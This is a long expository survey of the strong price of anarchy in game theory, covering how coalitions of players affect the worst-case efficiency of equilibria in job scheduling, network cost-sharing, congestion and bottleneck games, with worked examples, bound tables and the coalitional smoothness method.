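This bound is exact, because Andelman and colleagues had already found a game with m jobs that reaches it. For i from 2 to m, job i can run either on machine i, adding a load of i, or on machine i − 1, adding a load of 1. Job 1 can run on machine 1 or machine m, adding a load of 1 to either. If each job i from 2 to m runs on machine i − 1 and job 1 runs on machine m, every load is 1. If each job i runs on machine i instead, the loads are 1, 2, …, m.

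The worse outcome is a strong equilibrium. In any coalition whose members all change machines, the lowest-numbered member, job i, does not gain. If i is 1, the job already has a load of 1 and cannot do better. Otherwise its only alternative is machine i − 1, where job i − 1 is still running. The load there would be (i − 1) + 1 = i, the same as job i has now.

With four machines, the loads are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Jobs 2, 3 and 4 would all gain from the optimum, but they cannot reach it because job 1 has nothing to gain from moving. Job 1 would not lose anything either, so it could join them if coalitions were allowed to include members who neither gain nor lose. A small change to the loads prevents this. If the load of each job i on machine i is i(1 − δ) for a small δ, job 1 strictly prefers to stay, and every other job strictly prefers to stay as long as the job before it does. The ratio is then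 m(1 − δ), even when such coalitions are allowed.

This game has as many jobs as machines, so a coalition of m jobs includes every job. When there are more jobs than machines, a coalition of m jobs is only a small part of the whole, and the ratio can be much larger than m.

### Coalitions of limited size

For coalitions of at least m jobs but fewer than n, Andelman and colleagues proved an upper bound of order nm²/k and a lower bound of order n/k. Fiat and colleagues found the exact order:

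$$k\text{-strong price of anarchy} = \Theta\!\left(\frac{m\,(n-m+1)}{k-m+1}\right) \quad \text{for } k \ge m.$$

The lower bound comes from games in which one machine holds many small jobs, and a large job gains by moving there only if enough of the small ones leave. In an example with two machines, 100 jobs and k = 10, the large job adds a load of 1 to machine 1 or 11 to machine 2. Each of the 99 small jobs adds 1/9 to machine 1 or 1/99 to machine 2. The optimum puts the large job on machine 1 and the small jobs on machine 2, so each machine has a load of 1.

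If the jobs swap machines, both loads are 11. No small job gains by moving while the large job is on machine 2. If the large job moved to machine 1, the load there would be 12, minus 1/9 for every small job that leaves, so the large job gains only if at least ten small jobs leave. The smallest coalition that gains therefore has eleven members, and the outcome is a 10-strong equilibrium with a ratio of 11.

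The upper bound shows why the threshold is exactly m. Again let the optimum be 1, and form the group C as before, but use each job's machine in the optimum instead of the machine that runs it fastest. Suppose the lowest load in C is above 1. From each machine in C, choose as few jobs as possible whose total load exceeds 1 plus the difference between that machine's load and the lowest load in C. If all the chosen jobs moved to their machines in the optimum, each machine in C would receive at most 1 and end up below the old lowest load, so every chosen job would gain. In a k-strong equilibrium, the number of chosen jobs must therefore be more than k.

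If k is at least m, there are more chosen jobs than machines, so some machine contributes two or more. No single job on that machine was large enough to be chosen alone, so each job there has a load of at most m. The machine's total load is then at most m times its number of jobs, and the loads elsewhere in C are at most m − 1 higher. This is enough to make the ratio finite. Fiat and colleagues get the sharper bound by counting jobs more carefully.

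If k is less than m, a group with one job from each machine may exceed the limit of k, and those jobs can be any size. This happens in the rotation example.

For m = 4 machines and n = 100 jobs, the bounds are:

| Largest coalition k | m(n − m + 1)/(k − m + 1), constants omitted | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | not applicable | unbounded |
| 4 | 388 | between 291 and 388 |
| 20 | about 22.8 | between 17.1 and 43.1 |
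| 100 | 4 | exactly 4 |

The middle column gives only the order of growth, so its values are not bounds. The ranges for k = 4 and k = 20 come from the explicit constants that Fiat and colleagues prove, and the value for k = 100 is their exact result for strong equilibria.

The loss can still be very large once k crosses the threshold. With three machines and a million jobs, coalitions of three make the worst-case ratio finite, but it is at least about two million. For a fixed number of machines, the ratio stays bounded as n grows only if k grows in proportion to n. If the number of machines grows too, no coalition size keeps the ratio bounded, because it is m even when all the jobs can move together.

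### From specialised machines to identical ones

The gain from coalitions is much smaller when the machines are more alike. The table compares the worst-case ratios for Nash and strong equilibria. Chen and colleagues compiled the results for two machines.

| Machines | Nash, m machines | Strong, m machines | Nash, two machines | Strong, two machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | unbounded | m | unbounded | 2 |
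| Related | Θ(log m/log log m) | Θ(log m/(log log m)²) | 1.618 | 1.618 |
| Identical | 2m/(m + 1) | 2m/(m + 1) | 4/3 | 4/3 |

Chen and colleagues also study a case between related and unrelated machines, with two machines where each job has a favourite and runs s times slower on the other. The price of anarchy is (s³ + s² + s + 1)/(s² + s + 1), while the strong price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/s. When s = 1, the machines are identical and both ratios are 4/3. When s = 10, the price of anarchy is about 10, but the strong price of anarchy is at most 1.1.

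When s is large, specialisation therefore has opposite effects on the two ratios. It raises the Nash ratio because it makes a wrong assignment worse. It lowers the other ratio because jobs on the wrong machines are more likely to all gain from a swap, so such assignments are less likely to be stable against coalitions.

### Machines that differ only in speed

On related machines, the price of anarchy is bounded even without coalitions. Mansour, Wagner and Liebman (2010), in *Computational Game Theory*, give a short argument. The fastest of the m machines has at least 1/m of the total speed, so even if every job ran on it, its load would be at most m times the optimum. No job in a Nash equilibrium can have a higher load than this, since it could lower its load by moving to the fastest machine. The price of anarchy is therefore at most m.

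Artur Czumaj and Berthold Vöcking proved that the true order of the Nash ratio is much lower, Θ(log m/log log m). Fiat and colleagues examined whether their worst-case example remains an equilibrium when coalitions can deviate. The example uses groups of machines numbered from 0 to ℓ. Group 0 has a single machine, and each later group has more machines at half the speed of the group before. Every machine in group j runs ℓ − j jobs, each adding a load of 1.

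For ℓ = 9, the fastest machine has nine jobs and a load of 9, each machine in group 1 has a load of 8, and so on down to 0. If a job moves down one group, the load already there is lower by 1, but the job adds 2 because the machine is half as fast, so it ends up worse off. Moving to a faster group doesn't help, because the loads there are already higher. The outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If every job moved down one group, each could have a machine to itself, with a load of 2. The ratio is therefore at least 9/2, though this example needs 986,410 machines.

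A coalition of 36 jobs can upset this equilibrium:

- The nine jobs on the fastest machine each move to a different machine in group 2, where each adds a load of 4.
- Three of the old jobs on each of these nine machines move to the fastest machine, where each adds only 1/4.

The load on each of the nine group 2 machines becomes 7 + 4 − 3 = 8, so the load for the jobs that came from the fastest machine drops from 9 to 8. The load on the fastest machine becomes 27/4 = 6.75, so the load for the 27 jobs that moved there drops from 7 to 6.75. The same kind of swap works for every ℓ above 8.

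Fiat and colleagues then changed the construction so that no such swap is possible. They split each group into about log ℓ subgroups, each half as fast as the one before. A machine two groups away is then more than ℓ times slower, so a job that moved there would have a higher load than before even if it were alone on the machine. The outcome is therefore a strong equilibrium with a makespan of ℓ, while the optimum is at most 2. However, the new construction needs far more machines for the same ℓ, so ℓ is only of order log m/(log log m)².

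They also proved a matching upper bound, which they describe as their most technically challenging result. Allowing coalitions of every size therefore improves the worst case only by a factor of order log log m. With logarithms to base 2, log log m is only 5 for about four billion machines. On two machines, strong and Nash equilibria have the same overall worst case, and strong equilibria have a better bound only for a certain range of speed ratios.

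### Identical machines

On m identical machines, coalitions do not improve the worst case. Mansour and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2m/(m + 1). If the busiest machine has only one job, the outcome is optimal. Otherwise, its smallest job makes up at most half its load. At equilibrium, that job doesn't gain by moving, so every other machine must have at least half the load of the busiest one. The average load is then at least (m + 1)/(2m) of the highest load, and the optimum is at least the average.

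Andelman and colleagues gave an example with a strong equilibrium that reaches this bound. It has m large jobs of size 1 and m small jobs of size 1/m, to be scheduled on m machines. The optimum puts one of each on every machine, for a makespan of 1 + 1/m. In the strong equilibrium, two large jobs share one machine, m − 2 large jobs have a machine each, and all the small jobs share the last machine. The makespan is 2, so the ratio is 2/(1 + 1/m) = 2m/(m + 1). With four machines, the equilibrium loads are 2, 1, 1 and 1, the optimal makespan is 1.25, and the ratio is 1.6.

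Only the two large jobs that share a machine could have reason to start a deviation. A large job alone on a machine already has its lowest possible load, so it won't make room. One of the sharing jobs could gain by moving to the last machine if a small job left that machine. But the small jobs have a load of 1, and a small job would gain only if both large jobs left their shared machine. The two large jobs could not then both get a load below 2. Therefore no coalition of any size can leave this outcome, and the worst-case ratio is 2m/(m + 1) for every k.

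Coalitions can still upset some Nash equilibria on identical machines. With two machines, every Nash equilibrium is strong, but Andelman and colleagues give a counterexample with three machines and six jobs, of sizes 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3:

| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 + 5 = 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| After | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

No job gains by moving alone from the first arrangement. For example, a job of size 5 would see its load rise from 10 to 12. But if the two jobs of size 5 swap places with the two of size 3, the load falls from 10 to 9 for the jobs of size 5 and from 7 to 6 for the jobs of size 3. The two jobs of size 4 stay where they are, and their load rises from 7 to 9.

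The coalition's members have no reason to move again. A job of size 5 would gain by returning to machine 1 only if a job of size 3 left, and the smaller job would then have a load of at least 7 elsewhere instead of 6. The deviation is therefore credible, so the original Nash equilibrium is not even coalition-proof. The deviation lowers the ratio from 1.25 to 1.125 but doesn't reach the optimum, which puts a load of 8 on each machine.

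Feldman and Tamir (2014) proved in *Approximate Strong Equilibrium in Job Scheduling Games* that, on three identical machines, no coalition can leave a Nash equilibrium and reduce every member's load by a factor of more than 5/4. *Strong Stability of Nash Equilibria in Load Balancing Games* (2013) extends this limit to any larger number of machines. If moving takes effort, or if players ignore small gains, many of these equilibria may persist.

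The limit applies to the member who gains least. Feldman and Tamir show that another member of the same coalition can gain by an arbitrarily large factor, while the load of a job outside the coalition always grows by a factor of less than two. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given Nash equilibrium on three or more identical machines is strong. No efficient method is known for NP-hard problems, and most computer scientists think none exists, so jobs that could form a profitable coalition may be unable to find it.

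### Extending the bound to coalition-proof equilibria

The proof of the 2m − 1 bound for unrelated machines doesn't apply directly to coalition-proof equilibria, because jobs that had moved to the machines that run them fastest might gain by moving again. Andelman and colleagues suggest in a remark that this can be avoided by moving the coalition to an arrangement that is already stable.

Let the optimum be 1 again, and suppose that the busiest machine in a coalition-proof equilibrium had a load above 3m − 1. The equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so loads within the group C differ by at most m − 1, and every machine in C would have a load above 2m − 1. The smaller game in which the jobs in C can use only the machines in C has a strong equilibrium. By the earlier proof, its makespan is at most 2m − 1, because the machine that runs each job fastest is still available. All the jobs in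 C would therefore gain by switching to that equilibrium together.

They would also have no reason to move again. No subgroup could gain by rearranging itself within C, since the new arrangement is a strong equilibrium there. A job couldn't gain by leaving C either. Before the deviation, moving to an outside machine wouldn't have reduced its load, which was above 2m − 1. Its load is now lower and the outside machines are just as busy, so it has even less reason to leave.

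Andelman and colleagues say only that they believe their method extends in this way and that, for two machines, their proof of the bound of 2 seems to carry over. The steps do appear to work for any number of machines. If so, the worst-case ratio for coalition-proof equilibria would lie between m and 3m − 1, since every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof. The loss in these games would then be finite even when coalitions cannot make binding agreements, provided they can be of any size.

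## Shared costs and congestion: where coalitions help, change nothing or do harm (2006 to 2025)

Jobs on a shared machine slow each other down, but some resources cost each user less when more people share them. Neighbours who lay a cable together, for example, each pay less than they would alone. This gives players a reason to choose the link that others use, even if it costs far too much, and a coalition can switch to a cheaper one together. Coalitions help less with congested resources, and in some games they increase the total cost.

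### Two links with different prices

Suppose n players need to connect the same two points and can choose between two links. One link costs 1 and the other costs c, where c > 1. The users of a link split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each player pays c/n. A player who moves alone to the cheap link pays 1, so nobody moves as long as c is at most n.

If k players move together, each pays 1/k, so they gain only if 1/k < c/n. Smaller coalitions would pay more per member. The bad outcome is therefore k-strong for every c up to n/k, and at c = n/k the ratio is n/k. With 100 players, the ratio is 100 when players can only move alone, 50 when pairs can move together and 10 when groups of ten can. When all 100 can move together, the only equilibrium left is the optimum.

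The same is true of any network in which all players have the same start and destination. If all n players moved to the cheapest route, each would pay 1/n of its cost. In a strong equilibrium, at least one player must pay no more than that. No route is cheaper and at most n players can split the cost of a link, so this player must already share a cheapest route with everyone else.

### Removing players one at a time

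When players have different starts and destinations, they may disagree about which links are worth buying. Even so, the strong price of anarchy is at most the harmonic number H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Epstein and colleagues prove this with a removal argument:

1. Imagine that all n players move from the strong equilibrium to their routes in the optimum. At least one of them does not gain. Call this player n. Player n's present cost is at most their cost in the optimum.
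2. Leave player n on the old route and imagine that the other n − 1 players move. Again, at least one of them does not gain. Call this one player n − 1. Player n may happen to share some of the links, but that can only reduce the others' costs. So player n − 1 now pays at most what they would pay if the n − 1 players had the optimal routes to themselves.
3. Repeat until nobody is left, and add up the bounds.

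If x players use a link of cost c in the optimum, the first of them to drop out of the argument adds c/x to the sum, the next adds c/(x − 1), and the last adds c. Together they add c · H(x), which is at most c · H(n). Summing over the links of the optimum gives the result.

A larger version of the earlier game shows that the bound is exact. The common route again costs 1 + ε, and each player i from 1 to n also has a private route of cost 1/i. If everyone uses a private route, the total is H(n). Suppose j players move to the common route together. The highest-numbered of them has a number i of at least j, so this player's cost would rise from 1/i to (1 + ε)/j. No coalition of any size can therefore move without making at least one member worse off. This is also the only Nash equilibrium, so the ratio is about H(n) for every k, even for the best equilibrium.

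For coalitions of at most k players, Epstein and colleagues divide the players into n/k groups of k and apply the removal argument to each group separately. Each group pays at most H(k) times the optimum, so

$$\max\left\{\frac{n}{k},\, H(n)\right\} \;\le\; k\text{-strong price of anarchy} \;\le\; \frac{n}{k}\,H(k).$$

For 100 players, the bounds are:

| Largest coalition k | Worst-case ratio is at least | Worst-case ratio is at most |
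|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 75 |
| 10 | 10 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 18.0 |
| 50 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Unlike scheduling on unrelated machines, these games have no threshold. The ratio is finite even for k = 1 and falls gradually as k grows. It never becomes constant, because even when all players can move together it is H(n), which grows without limit. Coalitions containing a fixed fraction of the players are enough to reduce it to order log n.

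The upper bounds also hold if a link's cost rises with its number of users, as long as each extra user adds no more to the cost than the one before. The cost per user then still falls as more people join, and the removal argument relies only on this. *Network Cost-Sharing without Anonymity* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2015) proves tight bounds for links whose cost depends on who uses them, for example because some users need more bandwidth.

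Albers (2008), in *On the value of coordination in network design*, found the logarithmic bound independently. The journal version (2009) also covers undirected networks and players with different weights. In most of these settings, the worst strong equilibrium has essentially the same worst-case guarantee as the best Nash equilibrium. Somebody has to steer the players towards a good Nash equilibrium, but if coalitions of every size can form, any equilibrium the players reach will do about as well.

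### When the best equilibrium disappears

That comparison is between worst cases over many games. Within a single game, the best strong equilibrium can be much worse than the best Nash equilibrium, as in the earlier four-player example, where players 3 and 4 abandon the common route.

In the version with n players, each player i up to n − 2 has a private route of cost 1/i, and the last two have a joint route of cost 2/n. No outcome in which anyone uses the common route is 2-strong, and the outcome where nobody uses it is stable against coalitions of every size. Allowing pairs to deviate therefore causes the whole rise in the price of stability. With 100 players, it rises from 1 at k = 1 to about 5.2 at k = 2 and does not change for larger k.

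The increase cannot be larger than this in order of magnitude, because even the worst strong equilibrium costs at most H(n) times the optimum. Over the whole class there is no increase, since the game with n private routes already has a price of stability of about H(n) for k = 1.

### Letting players divide the bill

Equal splitting causes much of the remaining loss. In the two-player version with private routes of cost 1 and 1/2, player 2 refuses to pay half the cost of the common route. If the players could divide that cost freely, player 1 could pay 0.6 and player 2 could pay 0.4 + ε, and both would save money.

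Epstein and colleagues also studied this case, in which players offer an amount for each link and a link becomes available when the offers cover its cost. The price of anarchy can still be n, even with two parallel links. But if all players start from the same point, every strong equilibrium is optimal. To prove this, Epstein and colleagues suppose that the players pay more in total than the cheapest network connecting them all would cost. They then remove any branch of that network that costs at least as much as its users now pay. The remaining players can buy what is left and divide the cost so that each of them saves.

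Hoefer (2010), in *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games*, found the same contrast in problems such as set cover and facility location, where players share the cost of whatever serves them. The price of anarchy is of order n, but the strong price of anarchy is 1. The paper links strong equilibria to the core, which in cooperative game theory is the set of ways to divide a cost so that no group would do better on its own. Such a division may not exist, so a game with free bargaining may have no strong equilibrium.

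### Links with limited capacity

Feldman and Geri (2015), in *Do Capacity Constraints Constrain Coalitions?*, return to equal splitting and to players with the same start and destination, but limit how many players can use each link. The effect depends on the shape of the network. A series-parallel network is built from single links by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. An extension-parallel network is built the same way, except that when two pieces are joined end to end, one of them must be a single link.

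| Network | Nash, no limits | Strong, no limits | Nash, with limits | Strong, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension-parallel | n | 1 | n | H(n) |
| Series-parallel | n | 1 | n | n |
| Any | n | 1 | unbounded | unbounded |

Two players are enough to make the loss unbounded. Let the links from s to a and from b to t be free but hold one player each. The link from a to b is free, the links from s to b and from a to t cost 1 each, and a direct link from s to t costs R. In the optimum, one player goes through a and the other through b, for a total cost of 2. But if player 1 takes the free route from s to a to b to t, both limited links are full and player 2 has to pay R for the direct link. Player 1 pays nothing and has no reason to move, so this is a strong equilibrium, with a ratio of R/2.

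In series-parallel networks, the loss is at most n, but coalitions may not reduce it. Feldman and Geri use an equilibrium in which each of n players pays for one link of cost 1 and uses n − 1 free links. This can happen in a network with n stages, each with a free link for up to n − 1 players and a link of cost 1, and a bypass around all the stages that costs 1 + ε and holds one player. If one player took the bypass, the others could use only free links, and the total cost would fall from n to 1 + ε. No player switches, because the one who did would pay ε more. Members of a coalition that avoids the bypass can only redistribute their current costs among themselves, so they cannot all pay less.

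The removal argument fails in such networks because it places some players on their optimal routes while the others stay where they are, and capacity limits may not leave room for both. Feldman and Geri show that extension-parallel networks always have an optimum for which there is room, so the H(n) bound still holds. If no link holds more than q players, the bound improves to H(q), and if all links have the same capacity, every strong equilibrium is optimal. When players have different starts and destinations, however, the strong price of anarchy is unbounded even in a simple extension-parallel network.

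Capacity limits can also leave a game with no strong equilibrium. In another two-player example, one route costs 1 and holds one player. The other route starts with a link of cost 1.2, followed by a choice of two links. One costs 0.1 and holds one player, and the other costs 0.5. In the only Nash equilibrium, up to swapping the players, one player pays 1 for the first route and the other pays 1.3. If they share the 1.2 link instead, they pay 0.7 and 1.1, so both gain. But the player who pays 1.1 would then switch to the first route and pay 1.

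Feldman and Geri prove that the only networks that guarantee a strong equilibrium for all costs and capacities are chains of sections, each made up of separate parallel paths. Even the best strong equilibrium can be as inefficient as the table shows, up to a constant factor, so a coordinator who proposes a starting point may not help.

### When company makes things worse

In a congestion game, players choose sets of resources, and each resource's cost to its users rises with the number of players who choose it. The second step of the removal argument fails here because players who stay behind may raise the others' costs instead of reducing them.

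Christodoulou and Koutsoupias showed in *The Price of Anarchy of Finite Congestion Games* that, without coalitions, the worst Nash equilibrium has a total cost 5/2 times the optimum if costs rise linearly with the number of users. If the social cost is instead the highest cost of any player, the ratio is of order √n in asymmetric games with n players, where players can have different options.

Chien and Sinclair (2009), in *Strong and Pareto Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, studied whether the price of anarchy improves when only strong equilibria, or only Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria, are considered. In asymmetric games with linear costs, both ratios are exactly 5/2, which is no improvement. In symmetric games, where everyone has the same options, both are strictly smaller.

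A game with rows of two players shows how an outcome that costs 5/2 times the optimum can be stable against every coalition. Each player's cost for using a resource equals the number of players using it.

- Each player after the first row has two resources of their own, A and B.
- Instead of these, a player can use three resources that belong to the next row: both As and one of the Bs. The two players in a row use different Bs.
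- The first row's own option is a private resource of cost 5 for each player. Behind the last row are two more As and two more Bs that belong to nobody.

Suppose everyone uses the resources of the next row. Each A then has two users and each B has one, so every player's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If a player switches back to their own resources while the previous row does not move, their A has three users and their B has two, so their cost is still 5. In any coalition that moves, the members from the earliest row are in this position and gain nothing, so the outcome is a strong equilibrium.

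If everyone used their own resources, all players except the first two would incur a cost of 2. The players in the first row have nothing to gain, so they won't make room for those in the second, who therefore have nothing to gain either, and so on to the last row. With L rows, the ratio is at least 10L/(4L + 6), which is 2.17 for ten rows and 2.46 for a hundred, so the example needs more and more players to approach 5/2. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024), which deals with groups of limited size, criticises some earlier bounds for relying on an unlimited number of players.

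Such a chain is harder to build in a symmetric game, because players can copy each other's choice of resources. With linear costs, a player who does so incurs at most twice the other player's current cost. In a Nash equilibrium, no player's cost is therefore more than twice any other's, so one satisfied player is less able to block a group of very dissatisfied ones.

Chien and Sinclair also find that, with polynomial costs, coalitions help a great deal in symmetric games but hardly at all in asymmetric ones. But Hoefer and Skopalik show in *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria* that several problems of finding or recognising these better equilibria are computationally hard, even in seemingly special classes of congestion games.

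### Bottlenecks

In some networks, the slowest link matters more than the sum of all delays. De Keijzer, Schäfer and Telelis, in *The Strong Price of Anarchy of Linear Bottleneck Congestion Games*, study games in which a player's cost is the highest delay on any resource they use, and the social cost is the highest delay anywhere. Scheduling on identical or related machines is the special case in which each player uses one resource. These games always have a strong equilibrium.

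With m resources whose delays are proportional to the total weight of their users, the price of anarchy lies between m and 2m − 1, and the strong price of anarchy between m − 1 and m. Coalitions therefore improve the worst case by about a factor of two at most, and perhaps by nothing. They can help far more when the resources are identical. For m = 100, the bounds imply:

| Type of game | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = n |
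|---|---|---|---|
| Any linear delays | 100 to 199 | 99 to 199 | 99 to 100 |
| Identical resources, different options | at least 99 | at least 24 | at least 13 |
| Identical resources, same options | at least 50 | at least 10 | exactly 2 |

If players have different options, the strong price of anarchy on m identical resources is of order √m, so no coalition size makes it constant. If all players have the same options, it is 2. However, de Keijzer and colleagues prove a lower bound of m/(2k), rounded up, for coalitions of up to k players, so the price of anarchy can stay below a constant only if k grows in proportion to m. If the players have equal weights but the resources differ, the strong price of anarchy is exactly 2 when all players have the same options and at most of order √n when their options differ.

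If delays need not be linear, coalitions of every size can fail to improve the outcome, even with two players and three resources. Player 1 can use resource 1 or 2, and player 2 can use resource 2 or 3. Resource 1 has a small delay ε, and resource 3 has a large delay M. Resource 2 has a delay of ε for one user but M for two.

The optimum puts player 1 on resource 1 and player 2 on resource 2, so the highest delay is ε. If player 1 uses resource 2 instead, player 2 has a delay of M whichever resource they choose. Player 1 already has the lowest possible delay and won't move, so the outcome is a strong equilibrium with a ratio of M/ε. As in the capacity example, a tiny payment to player 1 would solve the problem.

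### Coalitions with fixed members

Coalitions can still do harm when their members can make such payments. In 2006, Ara Hayrapetyan, Éva Tardos and Tom Wexler proposed a model in which players are divided into coalitions in advance and each coalition, such as a firm with a fleet of lorries, minimises its members' total cost. They defined the price of collusion as the factor by which coalitions can make outcomes worse, and showed that it can be arbitrarily high.

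A game with three players and a single decision shows how this happens. Player 1 chooses X or Y, and M is a large number:

| Choice | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 | Cost to player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Y | 2 | 1 | M | M + 3 |

Acting alone, player 1 chooses X, which is optimal. If players 1 and 2 form a fixed coalition, they choose Y because it reduces their combined cost from 4 to 3. The total cost rises from 5 to M + 3, which is a 20-fold increase when M = 97.

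This does not contradict the rule that the k-strong price of anarchy cannot rise with k as long as equilibria exist. A k-strong equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium, and Y is not one, because player 1 would gain by switching back to X. X is a strong equilibrium, because player 1 would lose by joining any move to Y. The k-strong price of anarchy is therefore 1 for every k.

Fixed coalitions change the set of equilibria in two ways. They allow moves in which one member loses and another gains more, which can eliminate old equilibria. They also prevent members from acting alone, which can create new ones. Under the earlier sum-strong condition, any group can move if its members' total improves, but single players can still deviate, so only the first change occurs. The sets of equilibria then remain nested, and this game has no equilibrium for k = 2.

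Collusion is less harmful when the game is symmetric. Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler found that more cooperation always improves the outcome in load balancing with infinitely many tiny players who all have the same options. With a finite number of players, the price of collusion is at most 2. In *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow*, Harks studies players who can divide their traffic between routes. The price of anarchy is then at most the number of coalitions in symmetric load balancing, but it can be unbounded on general networks even with only two coalitions.

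*The Impact of Collusion on the Price of Anarchy* gives upper bounds for networks with polynomial delays. Huang (2011), in *Collusion in Atomic Splittable Routing Games*, shows that merging players is guaranteed to lower the social cost only under certain conditions on the network and its delays, even though merging brings more coordination.

### Exclusive groups of vehicles

Outsiders can also lose when coalitions form freely and every member must gain. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulated this in a two-route traffic network. Ten connected autonomous vehicles, which can coordinate their choices, share the road with five human drivers. At first everyone uses Route 0, the shorter one. This is a Nash equilibrium and minimizes total travel time.

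The traffic light where the routes meet has a 50-second cycle. It is normally green for 21 seconds for Route 0 and 19 seconds for Route 1. If at least two vehicles use Route 1, its green phase increases to 31 seconds from the next day, and Route 0's falls to 9. The researchers simulated all 1,024 combinations of choices by the ten connected vehicles and searched for coalitions whose members would all arrive sooner.

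They found that vehicles 1 and 5 could both gain by moving to Route 1, and they examined in detail what happens if vehicle 6 joins them. Travel times, in seconds, are:

| | Vehicle 0 | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 5 | Vehicle 6 | Vehicle 7 | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Route 0 | 27 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 51 | 48.3 |
| 1, 5 and 6 on Route 1 | 77 | 52 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 56.6 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 6 on Route 1 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 60 | 54.4 |
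| The same four and one human driver on Route 1 | 54 | 57 | 52 | 56 | 60 | 59.9 |

The three members save between 2 and 7 seconds each, while vehicle 0 takes 50 seconds longer. The human drivers, who cannot join the coalition, also take longer on average. Vehicle 0 can recover some of its loss by moving to Route 1 too, and one of the human drivers then gains by doing the same. After that, no single driver can save time by switching. Vehicle 1 is then only one second faster than at the start, and vehicle 0 takes twice as long as it did.

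The final outcome was already a Nash equilibrium before any coalition formed, so the price of anarchy has not risen. As in the cost-sharing example, the coalition moves the players from a good Nash equilibrium to a worse one. Psarou and colleagues did not search for further coalitions at the end, so the final outcome may not be a strong equilibrium.

The result requires the adaptive light. With fixed signals, vehicles on Route 1 could only delay those behind them, so the last coalition member to pass through would do at least as well by switching to Route 1 alone. In the initial equilibrium, no driver gains by switching alone. With the adaptive light, Route 1 gets faster when a second user arrives, which makes it somewhat like a shared-cost link.

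Suitable coalitions appeared in 244 combinations of signal timings and traffic levels, including some with 13 human drivers instead of five. But the network is deliberately tiny, and the coalition's leader must know everyone's travel time under every combination of choices. A large fleet operator might estimate these times by simulation, though checking every combination would soon become impossible on a real road network. No one yet knows how often such coalitions would form in ordinary traffic.

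## General methods for proving bounds (2013 to 2026)

The bounds for scheduling and for shared costs came from separate proofs, each specific to one kind of game. Later researchers looked for conditions that imply a bound for every game that meets them. One condition covers players with separate payoffs who can form coalitions of any size. Another covers coalitions of at most k agents, but only if all the agents share one objective.

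### Moving one player at a time

Tim Roughgarden's smoothness method, from 2009, is a standard way to bound the price of anarchy for Nash equilibria. Let W(s) be the welfare of an outcome s, and let s* be the optimum. In a Nash equilibrium, no player i gains by switching alone to their part of s*. Adding up these n inequalities gives

$$W(s) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(s^*_i, s_{-i}),$$

where $s_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's strategies in s. Suppose the sum is at least λW(s*) − μW(s) for every outcome s. Then W(s) ≥ λW(s*) − μW(s), so the price of anarchy is at most (1 + μ)/λ.

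This bound also holds for every k-strong equilibrium, since every k-strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. But it doesn't improve as k grows, because the proof uses only deviations by single players. In the game where three players must all act, a player who starts to act while the others abstain still gets 0. The sum is then 0, no λ above 0 works, and the method gives no bound. This is correct for Nash equilibria, where the ratio is infinite, but the ratio for strong equilibria is 1.

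### The removal argument

To make use of coalitions, a proof has to consider several players switching strategies at once. The removal argument that gave the bound for shared costs does this, and it also works for payoffs. Suppose all n players consider switching from a strong equilibrium s to the optimum s*. At least one of them would not gain, so we remove that player, who stays at s, and repeat the argument with the rest. If the players are numbered in the order they are removed, player i's payoff at s is at least what they would get if players i to n switched to s* and the others stayed at s. Adding these n inequalities gives a lower bound on W(s).

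A network contribution game illustrates the argument. In these games, people divide a budget of effort among their friendships. Each friendship produces a value that depends on both friends' efforts, and the two split that value equally. Suppose A, B, C and D stand in a line, and neighbours are friends. A friendship produces nothing unless both friends put all their effort into it. If they do, A–B and C–D are worth 2 each, and B–C is worth 2.2.

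If B and C work together, they get 1.1 each, and A and D get nothing. This is a strong equilibrium, because B and C already have their highest possible payoffs and the other two can achieve nothing without them. Its welfare is 2.2, while the optimum pairs A with B and C with D for a welfare of 4. The removal argument runs as follows:

| Players who consider switching | Player set aside | Payoff now | Payoff if these players switched |
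|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B | 1.1 | 1 |
| A, C, D | C | 1.1 | 1 |
| A, D | A | 0 | 0 |
| D | D | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.2 | 2 |

The last column adds up to half of the optimal welfare. If this holds for every outcome and every order of removal, every strong equilibrium has at least half of the optimal welfare.

### Coalitional smoothness

Yoram Bachrach, Vasilis Syrgkanis, Éva Tardos and Milan Vojnović turned this into a general condition in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics*. A game with non-negative payoffs is (λ, μ)-coalitionally smooth if there is an outcome s* such that, for every outcome s and every way of numbering the players,

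$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\big(s^*_{i,\dots,n},\; s_{1,\dots,i-1}\big) \ge \lambda\, W(\text{optimum}) - \mu\, W(s).$$

In the i-th term, players i to n have switched to s*, and players 1 to i − 1 still play s. The inequality must hold for every numbering of the players because nobody knows in advance who will refuse to switch.

The bound follows in two lines. By the removal argument, some numbering makes W(s) at least as large as the sum on the left. Therefore W(s) ≥ λW(optimum) − μW(s), and the strong price of anarchy is at most

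$$\frac{1+\mu}{\lambda}.$$

The formula is the same as for ordinary smoothness, but the sum is often much larger because later players no longer switch alone. For costs, the bound is λ/(1 − μ). The shared-cost games of Epstein and colleagues are (H(n), 0)-coalitionally smooth, which gives their bound of H(n).

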